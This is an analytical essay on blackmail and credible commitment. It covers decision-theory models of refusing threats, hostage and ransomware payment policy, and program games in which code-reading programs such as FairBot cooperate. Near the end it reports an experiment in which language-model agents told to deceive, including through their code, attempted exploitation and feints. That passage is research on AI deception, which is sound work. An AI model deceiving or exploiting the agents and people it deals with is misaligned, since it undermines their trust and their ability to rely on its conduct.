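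Most blackmailers can read people only roughly. Suppose a blackmailer sorts payers from refusers with accuracy *s*, in the group where 40 percent pay. If *s* is below two thirds, more than 25 percent of the people who look like refusers are payers, so she threatens everybody. Above two thirds, she threatens only those who look like payers. A refuser then loses 30(1 − *s*) on average and a payer loses 10*s*. At 70 percent accuracy the refuser loses 9 and the payer 7, while at 90 percent the refuser loses 3 and the payer 9. Being a refuser is better only if *s* is above 75 percent, which is well above the roughly 60 percent that strangers managed in the prisoner's dilemma experiments.

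If the demand is *R* and the threatened harm is *H*, refusing is better than paying only when the blackmailer can tell refusers from payers with accuracy above *H*/(*H* + *R*). This assumes she is accurate enough to spare people who look like refusers. A person who would lose a thousand times the demand by refusing needs blackmailers to read him correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time. Small demands backed by threats of severe harm are therefore the hardest to deter by refusing.

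### The victim's arithmetic

So far the blackmailer has always carried out her threat, but once the victim has refused, doing so only leaves her worse off, so he has to judge whether she will. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a March 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) has the victim choose whether to resist or comply. The blackmailer can then accept his answer or punish him.

Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* gives an example in which the victim loses 20 if he complies. If he resists, he loses 100 if the blackmailer punishes him and nothing if she doesn't. Like the firm that faced a strike, he should comply if the chance of punishment is high enough, here above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. It is the loss from complying divided by the loss from being punished, so in the earlier model it is 10/30, or one third.

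Ellsberg lists four ways the threatener can push the victim's estimate of the chance that she will carry out her threat above his critical risk. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up something valuable that she forfeits if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or appear irrational, which is easiest if she really is.

The blackmailer doesn't need to convince her target that she will always carry out her threat. If she has a device that makes her carry out just over a third of her threats, payers will still pay, and she loses less when people refuse. The share of payers that makes a threat worthwhile then falls from 25 percent to about 16 percent. She would therefore gain by threatening a group in which 20 percent pay, while a blackmailer who always punishes refusal would not.

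Ellsberg took his example from a newspaper. In December 1958, a "little old lady" handed a New York bank teller a note threatening to throw a glass of acid in his face, and he gave her $3,420. Tim Harford retells the story in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) and adds that the glass contained tap water when police arrested her during a second robbery. The teller had little reason to refuse, because the money belonged to the bank. He would lose almost nothing by complying, so his critical risk was close to zero.

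Banks responded by installing locks and alarms that their staff could not override. A teller who can't open the safe has to refuse a robber's demand, even if he would rather comply, and any robber who knows about the lock can see that.

A victim can also make carrying out the threat riskier for the blackmailer. Harford cites the judge Richard Posner's point that a victim who is not himself a criminal can go to the police, and has no reason not to once the blackmailer has revealed the secret. If the prospect of a longer sentence raises *e* from 2 to 20, the model's threshold rises from 25 to 70 percent.

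### Bombs and coconuts

Someone who refuses to pay blackmail will occasionally face a threat anyway. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* uses such a case against Gauthier, whose defence of constrained maximisation relied on the principle that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Two people live on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. The man has a bomb and hopes to enslave the woman by regularly threatening to set it off, so he makes himself a *threat-fulfiller*, who always does what he has threatened. The woman makes herself a *threat-ignorer*, who never gives in, because that is her only way to stay free. He can see that she has done this, so he has nothing to gain by threatening her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he tells her that he will blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut. If both act on the dispositions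 they have acquired, she refuses, he sets off the bomb, and they die.

Gauthier at first accepted that the woman should keep the coconut, because she'd had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. He later revised his principle so that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The woman no longer has such a reason, so she may hand over the coconut.

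Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had saved her life some years earlier. Acquiring the disposition has then made her life go better on the whole, even if it kills her today, so under Gauthier's revised principle she should again refuse. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she gives in. He argues that bringing about her own death at this point would be irrational, even though the disposition once saved her life.

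Gauthier could narrow his principle further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it makes one's life go better. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but Parfit points out that it ruins the argument about promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating agreements, but it can be a burden when they have to keep one, as it is for the hitchhiker at the cash machine. This narrower principle implies that he should keep the money, which is what Gauthier set out to deny.

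Parfit takes another case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that such acts are rational, since they help to convince the robber. But if the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the act would still be rational, as Gauthier's view implies, because it results from a useful state of mind.

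Parfit's conclusion, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it, seems right as a claim about the ordinary meaning of "rational". It doesn't change the practical advice, since he and Gauthier agree that the man should take the drug and that the woman had good reason to become a threat-ignorer.

The disagreement could still matter to somebody who wants to become a refuser. Gauthier claimed, when writing about nuclear deterrence, that people who think retaliation would be irrational can't sincerely intend to retaliate. Parfit grants that this may often be a problem, and that such people might need drugs or hypnosis to acquire the disposition to retaliate. He doubts they could adopt Gauthier's theory instead, because it is hard to make oneself believe something merely because the belief would be useful.

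### Refusing by calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a way to refuse without drugs. In *functional decision theory*, an agent asks what would happen if his decision procedure gave each possible answer in his situation, rather than what this particular act will cause. An accurate predictor bases her prediction on that procedure, so if the procedure gave a different answer, her prediction would have been different too.

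In one example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a computer program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, but it stops if the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts perfectly whether he would pay, and she starts the program only if he would.

A causal decision theorist who learns that the program is running compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. A functional decision theorist compares the two answers his decision procedure could give. If it answers "pay", the blackmailer will start the program and he will lose $1,000, but if it answers "refuse", she won't start it and he will lose nothing. His procedure therefore answers "refuse".

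Functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusing. Suppose the blackmailer targets every payer but also targets some refusers by mistake. If she targets 0.09 percent of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 a payer loses. If she targets 0.11 percent, a refuser loses $1,100 on average, and the theory recommends paying.

*XOR blackmail*, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015, shows how a predictor can take money from people without threatening them at all. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested his house, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends him the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

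- The house has no termites, and he will pay.
- The house has termites, and he will not pay.

"XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both". The letter explains all this, and the homeowner knows it is accurate. There are four cases:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| He would pay | Letter arrives, he loses $1,000 | No letter, he loses $1,000,000 |
| He would refuse | No letter, he loses nothing | Letter arrives, he loses $1,000,000 |

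An evidential decision theorist who opens the letter will be sure that his house is sound if he pays and that it has termites if he refuses. He pays because paying is much better news about the house.

Paying has no effect on whether a house has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. Termites cost both groups the same amount, but payers lose another $990 because the predictor writes to every payer whose house is sound, and each of them sends the money.

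Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing to pay, because paying can't cause the house to be sound. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, but because a different answer from the homeowner's procedure would change who gets letters without changing whether the house has termites.

The predictor's letter is not blackmail in this section's sense, because she does not harm the homeowner if he refuses. She also writes to a known refuser whenever he has termites, whereas a rational blackmailer never writes to one.

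### Objections to refusing

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the theory gives insane advice about blackmail. He imagines a man who has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep it secret. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the man is certain that he will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory tells him not to pay, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

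If we value ruin in this example at $1,000,000, then by the calculation above, functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so a functional decision theorist would pay her the dollar. Schwarz's objection still applies to a predictor with that accuracy.

Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who already face the demand, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse lose everything. Refusers come out ahead only if the comparison also counts the demands they never received. Schwarz accepts that this second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, and that selfish agents often do better on average if they follow functional decision theory. But he doesn't think this makes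 it the right theory of choice, and he notes that somebody could equally set out to punish its followers.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly allows that it may sometimes be best to be the type of agent that follows the theory. This doesn't settle whether the theory's advice is right. If a demon tortured everyone who was rational, being rational would be a misfortune, but people's reasoning would be no worse.

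In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows the theory, he has children and is miserable. The right choice under the theory depends on the effects of everyone following it, including people now dead, and not only on the effects of the man's own disposition.

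The theory itself also has a gap. An agent's decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different answer from its actual one is like supposing that a false sum is true. Schwarz points out that nobody has explained how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem.

The engineer's comparison is the relevant one for somebody choosing which disposition to have and whether to show it. Schwarz and his opponents largely agree that, on this comparison, a known refuser is better off. Schwarz suggests that a strong sense of pride is a simpler way to become one, since a proud man may prefer ruining both himself and the blackmailer to paying. In the model, a victim would lose 10 by paying and 30 by refusing, so refusing is his best option if he values his pride at more than 20, even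 under causal decision theory. Anyone who knows how proud he is can predict that he will refuse.

### A blackmailer who ignores refusals

If victims can commit themselves to refusing, blackmailers can commit themselves to making threats regardless of whether they expect payment. Against such a blackmailer, a known refuser suffers the threatened harm. Some people conclude that the two commitments cancel out and decision theory can't favour either side.

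The payoffs from the model show how much of this is right. The blackmailer's payoff comes first:

| | Victim would pay | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer makes the threat** | 9, −10 | −3, −30 |
| **Blackmailer leaves him alone** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In one, the blackmailer makes the threat and her target pays. In the other, she leaves him alone because he would refuse. As in chicken, each side does best to give way on learning that the other is already committed. The objection is right that refusing doesn't let anyone escape the race to commit first.

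However, committing to threaten costs more than committing to refuse. A refuser whom everybody can read never has to do anything, while a blackmailer spends 1 on every threat and another 2 whenever a victim refuses. If she binds herself to threaten everybody, she gains 9 from each payer and loses 3 on each refuser, so she needs more than a quarter of her victims to pay to make a profit. If everybody settled on refusing before hearing of her, she loses money on every threat. She would do better to stay flexible and look for payers.

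The victim faces a similar calculation. Suppose a share *c* of would-be blackmailers are committed to threatening everyone, while the rest threaten only people they expect to pay. A readable payer loses 10 per encounter, and a readable refuser loses 30*c* on average, so refusing is better as long as fewer than a third of blackmailers are committed. Which commitment does better therefore depends on how common each already is, much as a newcomer's decision to enter a market depends on how many chain stores fight.

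A refuser also has to decide which demands count as blackmail. Like Kokotajlo's two AI systems, two countries negotiating over tariffs may each see the other's demand as a threat and their own as fair, in this case because they disagree about what the default is.

### What kidnappers do

Several governments have announced that they will not pay ransoms. Since 1973, the United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists holding hostages, and Britain has a similar policy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews the evidence on whether this protects their citizens.

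Kidnapping totals don't show that refusing to pay deters kidnappers, but they are weak evidence either way because they also depend on how many people from each country live and travel in dangerous places. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. It also lists 149 cases with British victims, 143 with French victims and 108 with German victims, although the French and German governments reportedly do pay ransoms.

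Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model to estimate how concessions affected later kidnappings in three groups of countries that conceded at different rates. They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and between 26 and 57 percent more in 1978–2013. They argued that kidnappers would have taken more Americans and Britons if the American and British governments had been readier to pay.

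Two other studies that Jenkins discusses found no sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at West Point, concluded in 2015 that jihadist groups often seize whoever happens to be within reach. In 2017, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman looked at 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

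Policy may matter more once kidnappers have a hostage. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. In Mellon's data, such groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. This resembles the fate of the hidden refuser in the model. If kidnappers seize people before learning their nationality, a policy of refusing to pay can't prevent the kidnapping, and the hostage suffers for it. Jenkins cautions that the groups' hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference.

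A refusal policy can also fail because kidnappers don't believe it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Families, companies and other governments have also paid for Americans. In the data that Brandt and his colleagues used, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of cases with American hostages in 2001–2013, compared with 23.8 percent for the ten countries with a reputation for paying. The American rate is less than half the other, but a kidnapper who knew these figures still couldn't count on either refusal or payment.

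Some kidnappers have little interest in the ransom. They may want publicity, or a hostage to shield them from air strikes, and they can get either even if the government refuses to pay. In the model, a blackmailer loses 3 if she threatens a known refuser and then carries out the threat. If the publicity is worth more than 3 to her, she will do it anyway.

There is better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers. In September 1969, Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners in exchange. It released 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. In Argentina, the government refused to pay, but companies paid. The guerrillas turned to kidnapping executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal seems to have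 protected officials partly by shifting the kidnappings to executives.

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers deters them more than refusing to pay does. American families routinely pay ransoms in ordinary criminal kidnappings in the United States, yet the crime is uncommon because the kidnappers usually go to prison. The model also shows this effect: if the risk of prison raises *k* above 10, it isn't worth threatening anybody, even a person who is certain to pay.

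### Banning ransomware payments

A government can try to make people refuse ransom demands by making it illegal to pay. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, but according to Jenkins the bans had little apparent effect. Britain now plans a similar ban on *ransomware* payments, which criminals demand after using software to lock or steal an organisation's data.

The UK government opened a consultation on the plan in January 2025. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 percent of respondents supported a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and 60 percent thought it would deter attacks on them. That July the government said it would go ahead, but by mid-2026 the plan seemed to have stalled. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that it was missing from both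 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, and a cyber action plan from earlier that year.

On 3 December 2026, the UK government revived its plan to ban ransom payments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils, and infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The government intends to include it in its National Security Bill. It is not yet law, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and didn't explain how the government would enforce the ban. Other businesses will still be allowed to pay, but CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* reports that medium and large ones will have to tell the authorities when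 they do.

The Cabinet Office expects criminals to lose interest in organisations that can't pay them, but judging by the model, this will be difficult to achieve. Leaving a victim's files locked costs a gang almost nothing, so *e* is close to zero and the threshold is roughly *k*/*R*. If an attack costs $20,000 and a ransom brings in $500,000, the gang makes a profit if more than 4 percent of its victims pay. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that fewer than 30 percent of victims paid in 2025. That was the lowest rate on record, but the gangs still collected about $820 million.

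The ban will therefore protect a hospital only if attackers can tell it apart from other victims and bother to do so. Help Net Security also reports on a workshop at the defence think tank RUSI in early 2025, where some of the 38 participants doubted that they would, arguing that most attackers attack whoever they can and that Britain probably has less than a tenth of the world's victims. If Britain had 5 percent of them and none ever paid again, a worldwide payment rate of 30 percent would fall only to 28.5 percent, a change that a gang would hardly notice if it doesn't look at who its victims are.

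Like the Argentine guerrillas, a gang that does look could turn to private companies that are still free to pay. In Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that banning payments will stop the attacks and says that a ban would have to be much broader to do so. The government has said that banning payments by all private companies would be disproportionate.

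Attackers also have to believe that the organisations covered by the ban will obey it. Those that pay could be fined, which would make giving in expensive, as the house buyer's bet does. For the victim in the model, who would lose 10 by paying and 30 by refusing, the fine would have to exceed 20. A hospital that can't treat its patients could lose far more than any fine the government is willing to impose. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether to allow exemptions. An exemption for emergencies might save lives during an attack, but attackers would also learn from it how much damage they must do before a hospital is allowed to pay.

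## Programs that read each other's code

Attackers can't read the minds of a hospital's managers to check that they would obey a ban on ransom payments. If the managers left the decision to a computer program and published its code, attackers could read the code to check that the program would refuse to pay. When both sides act through programs, each program can also read the other's code before acting.

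A game played this way is a *program game*. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. He showed that programs in such an equilibrium can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

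Two players who both submit this program get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 0, because it defects. Switching to defection changes the text that the other program reads, and so changes what that program does, whereas in the ordinary game a player can switch while the other player's choice stays the same.

Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in any game with finitely many players and actions. It can support any result that the players could produce with pure or mixed strategies, as long as each gets at least what he could secure if all the others tried to hold him down. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 0. The result can be unfair. Suppose both players submit the same program, which, if the texts match, makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5, but player 1 has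 no reason to submit another program, because he would then get at most 0. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that the players will settle on it.

They also have to submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

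Another approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise does what the other program does against it. When two of these meet, every simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain has about 1/ε levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back to the real players. If ε is 1 percent, always defecting against this program earns 3 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.03, while cooperating earns 2.

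With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the simulations multiply, because each one starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

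Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so joint cooperation and joint defection both look consistent.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that a reliable proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" only when it can also prove X itself.

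Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and X will be true. This argument relies only on the programs' code, so it can be carried out within the proof system. The system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", and by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

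To prove the theorem, logicians construct a sentence L that amounts to "if there is a proof of L, then X is true". Suppose L had a proof. The system could check that proof and combine its existence with L to prove X. We are assuming the system can show that X is true if X has a proof. So if there is a proof of L, X is true. This statement is L, so we have proved L. Since L now has a proof, X follows.

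Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect only because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. By the same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more trusting than FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when a FairBot meets a CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

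Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but exploits unconditional cooperators. To get PrudentBot's cooperation, a program must therefore be readable enough to show that it would punish defection as well as cooperate with PrudentBot.

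PrudentBot's extra check is harder. To prove that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search will fail, which requires showing that FairBot's proof system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to use a stronger system for this step.

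A real program also can't search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows that FairBots that stop searching at a maximum proof length still cooperate, provided the maximum is large enough.

### How much must be visible

These programs read each other's complete code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives only a signal that gives the probability of each program it might be facing.

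A player has *undetectable deviations* if he can always change what his program does without changing the signal that the other program receives. More exactly, for any program he might submit, any signal it might receive and any action he might prefer, there is a program that takes that action on that signal and gives the other program the same signal as the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, every pure equilibrium of the program game has the same outcome as some pure equilibrium of the ordinary game.

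Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1 could have done better with another action against what player 2's program did. He could then have submitted a look-alike program that takes that action. Player 2's program would have received the same signal and acted the same way, so player 1 would have gained, contradicting the assumption of equilibrium. Each player's action must therefore be a best response to the other's. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the ordinary game is still an equilibrium outcome, because each player can submit a program that ignores its signal and takes the equilibrium action.

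In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only joint defection, even if the signals reveal a lot else. A player might learn who wrote the other program, what language it uses and how it performed in a thousand tests, but this doesn't help if the author could have made the program defect in the real game without changing any of these things.

But most of the code can stay hidden. The theorem no longer applies if replacing a cooperative program with a treacherous one always changes the signal, because the other program can then respond to the change.

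### Eight programs and a blurred view

Duclaux and colleagues tested how cooperation depends on transparency by letting players choose among eight programs, with the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 used above.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | The other program would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | The other would defect against DefectBot |
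| OBot | The other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | The other would defect against DefectBot, but cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| FairBot, with limited proofs | It finds a proof that the other cooperates |
| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the other defects |

When each program can read the other completely, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. In another, they always defect and each gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both programs then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each player averages 1.5.

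In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot at least one time in nine. They can submit CooperateBot and TitForTatBot the rest of the time, but only because FairBot keeps exploitative programs out. If a player submits CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time, DefectBot earns more than 2 against that player. CooperateBot relies on FairBot for protection from exploitation, much as people who would pay a blackmailer rely on others who would refuse.

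Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations to see which equilibrium a population would reach. Each started with a random mixture of programs, and programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation.

They then made the signals less precise, so that a program received probabilities for all eight programs, with more weight on those that resembled the one it was facing. They measured *transparency* as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. They also varied the programs' *caution*. At a caution of 80 percent, a program cooperated only if its signal gave at least 80 percent probability to programs it would cooperate with.

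The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. In one version, programs counted as similar if they behaved alike, and in the other if their code was alike.

| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

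When caution was 80 percent and transparency for behaviour was 0.47, every equilibrium was joint defection. Raising transparency to just 0.48 produced a fully cooperative equilibrium, which every simulated population reached. Below the thresholds, populations ended in joint defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

So a program that accepts some risk can cooperate with a partner whose code it reads only roughly, but certainty requires reading all of it. Once some risk is accepted, even FairBot can be exploited, because its proofs may not cover the program it faces.

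The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on the choice of eight programs, and two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that FairBot can't find these proofs. If it can, about 96 percent of the fully transparent populations still reach full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at each level of caution.

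### When the reader is a language model

FairBot works because its designers made it easy to reason about. Programs by different authors can be much harder to analyse. In a 2013 tournament on the website LessWrong, entrants submitted programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts that analysing opponents' code worked so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played randomly.

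Language models can often predict what unfamiliar code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports a test in which models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time with the comments removed and the strategies' names disguised, and 84 percent with every other name in the code also replaced by meaningless text. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

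Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game, after which each side could read the other's code and write a new program. This cycle ran ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped, including in how they wrote their code.

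The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, and only they feinted often, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

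The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to their opponents, but by rewriting their programs between matches and reacting to moves. Players who meet repeatedly can therefore learn from a record of past play much of what they would learn from reading code. These experiments covered only two games with two players each, and the models' training data probably included many well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma.

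Glass leaves out the code altogether. In his game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the *dictator*, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass ran nine strategies against each other and themselves, in both roles:

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Score |
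|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except overly generous ones | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Those it would share with if it followed their strategy and they always shared | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who reciprocate cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
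| Intelligence | Those whose choice depends on the recipient in a complex way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everybody | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Glass had two other language models judge the same pairs, and they agreed with the first on 96 and 98 percent of decisions. When Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the document, as with two FairBots. No theorem determines the choice here, and the model chose sharing because it judged Mirror to be cooperative in spirit.

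Glass assumes that extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. He values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*), so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. A strategy loses 3.43 if a dictator wrongly takes it for a selfish one and keeps everything. It loses only 0.68 if, as dictator, it misjudges a recipient and shares by mistake. The loss from being misread is therefore about five times the loss from misreading another strategy, so an author gains more by making a strategy clear than by making it better at judging others. If 60 units were worth twice as much as 30, the two losses would be equal, and sharing would create no joint gain.

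Strategies that are clear can still conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards the selfish. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both favour cooperation and the model reads both correctly. They differ on which behaviour deserves punishment, as do Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different ideas of fairness.

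### Revealing secrets only to those who reciprocate

A player may want others to know some of its private information but fear what they would do with the rest. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country A proposes a way to divide it, and country B accepts or fights. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak.

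Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 or 0.2 from fighting. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong. If A offers B 0.7, B always accepts and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.2, only a weak B accepts, but A averages 0.66. A therefore offers 0.2, and B goes to war if it is strong.

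A strong B would like to prove its strength by letting A's inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. A sneak attack there would gain A 0.1 and make B lose 0.3, while A would lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong place. A won't attack if it has to guess, but it would after an inspection. Even if A then offered a strong B 0.7, B would end up with 0.4, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

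In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, both sides act through programs that control what they disclose as well as what they do. B's program reveals B's information only if A's program will disclose in return and keep to an agreed division without attacking. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes A. For example, they might agree to give B 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. A strong B then gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting, and A averages 0.68.

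Programs that read each other's code can provably support any feasible result in which each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it, including the efficient ones, which nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. The punishers have to keep their secrets from the player they are punishing, since that player could use them to soften the punishment. A player who published everything would lose this protection.

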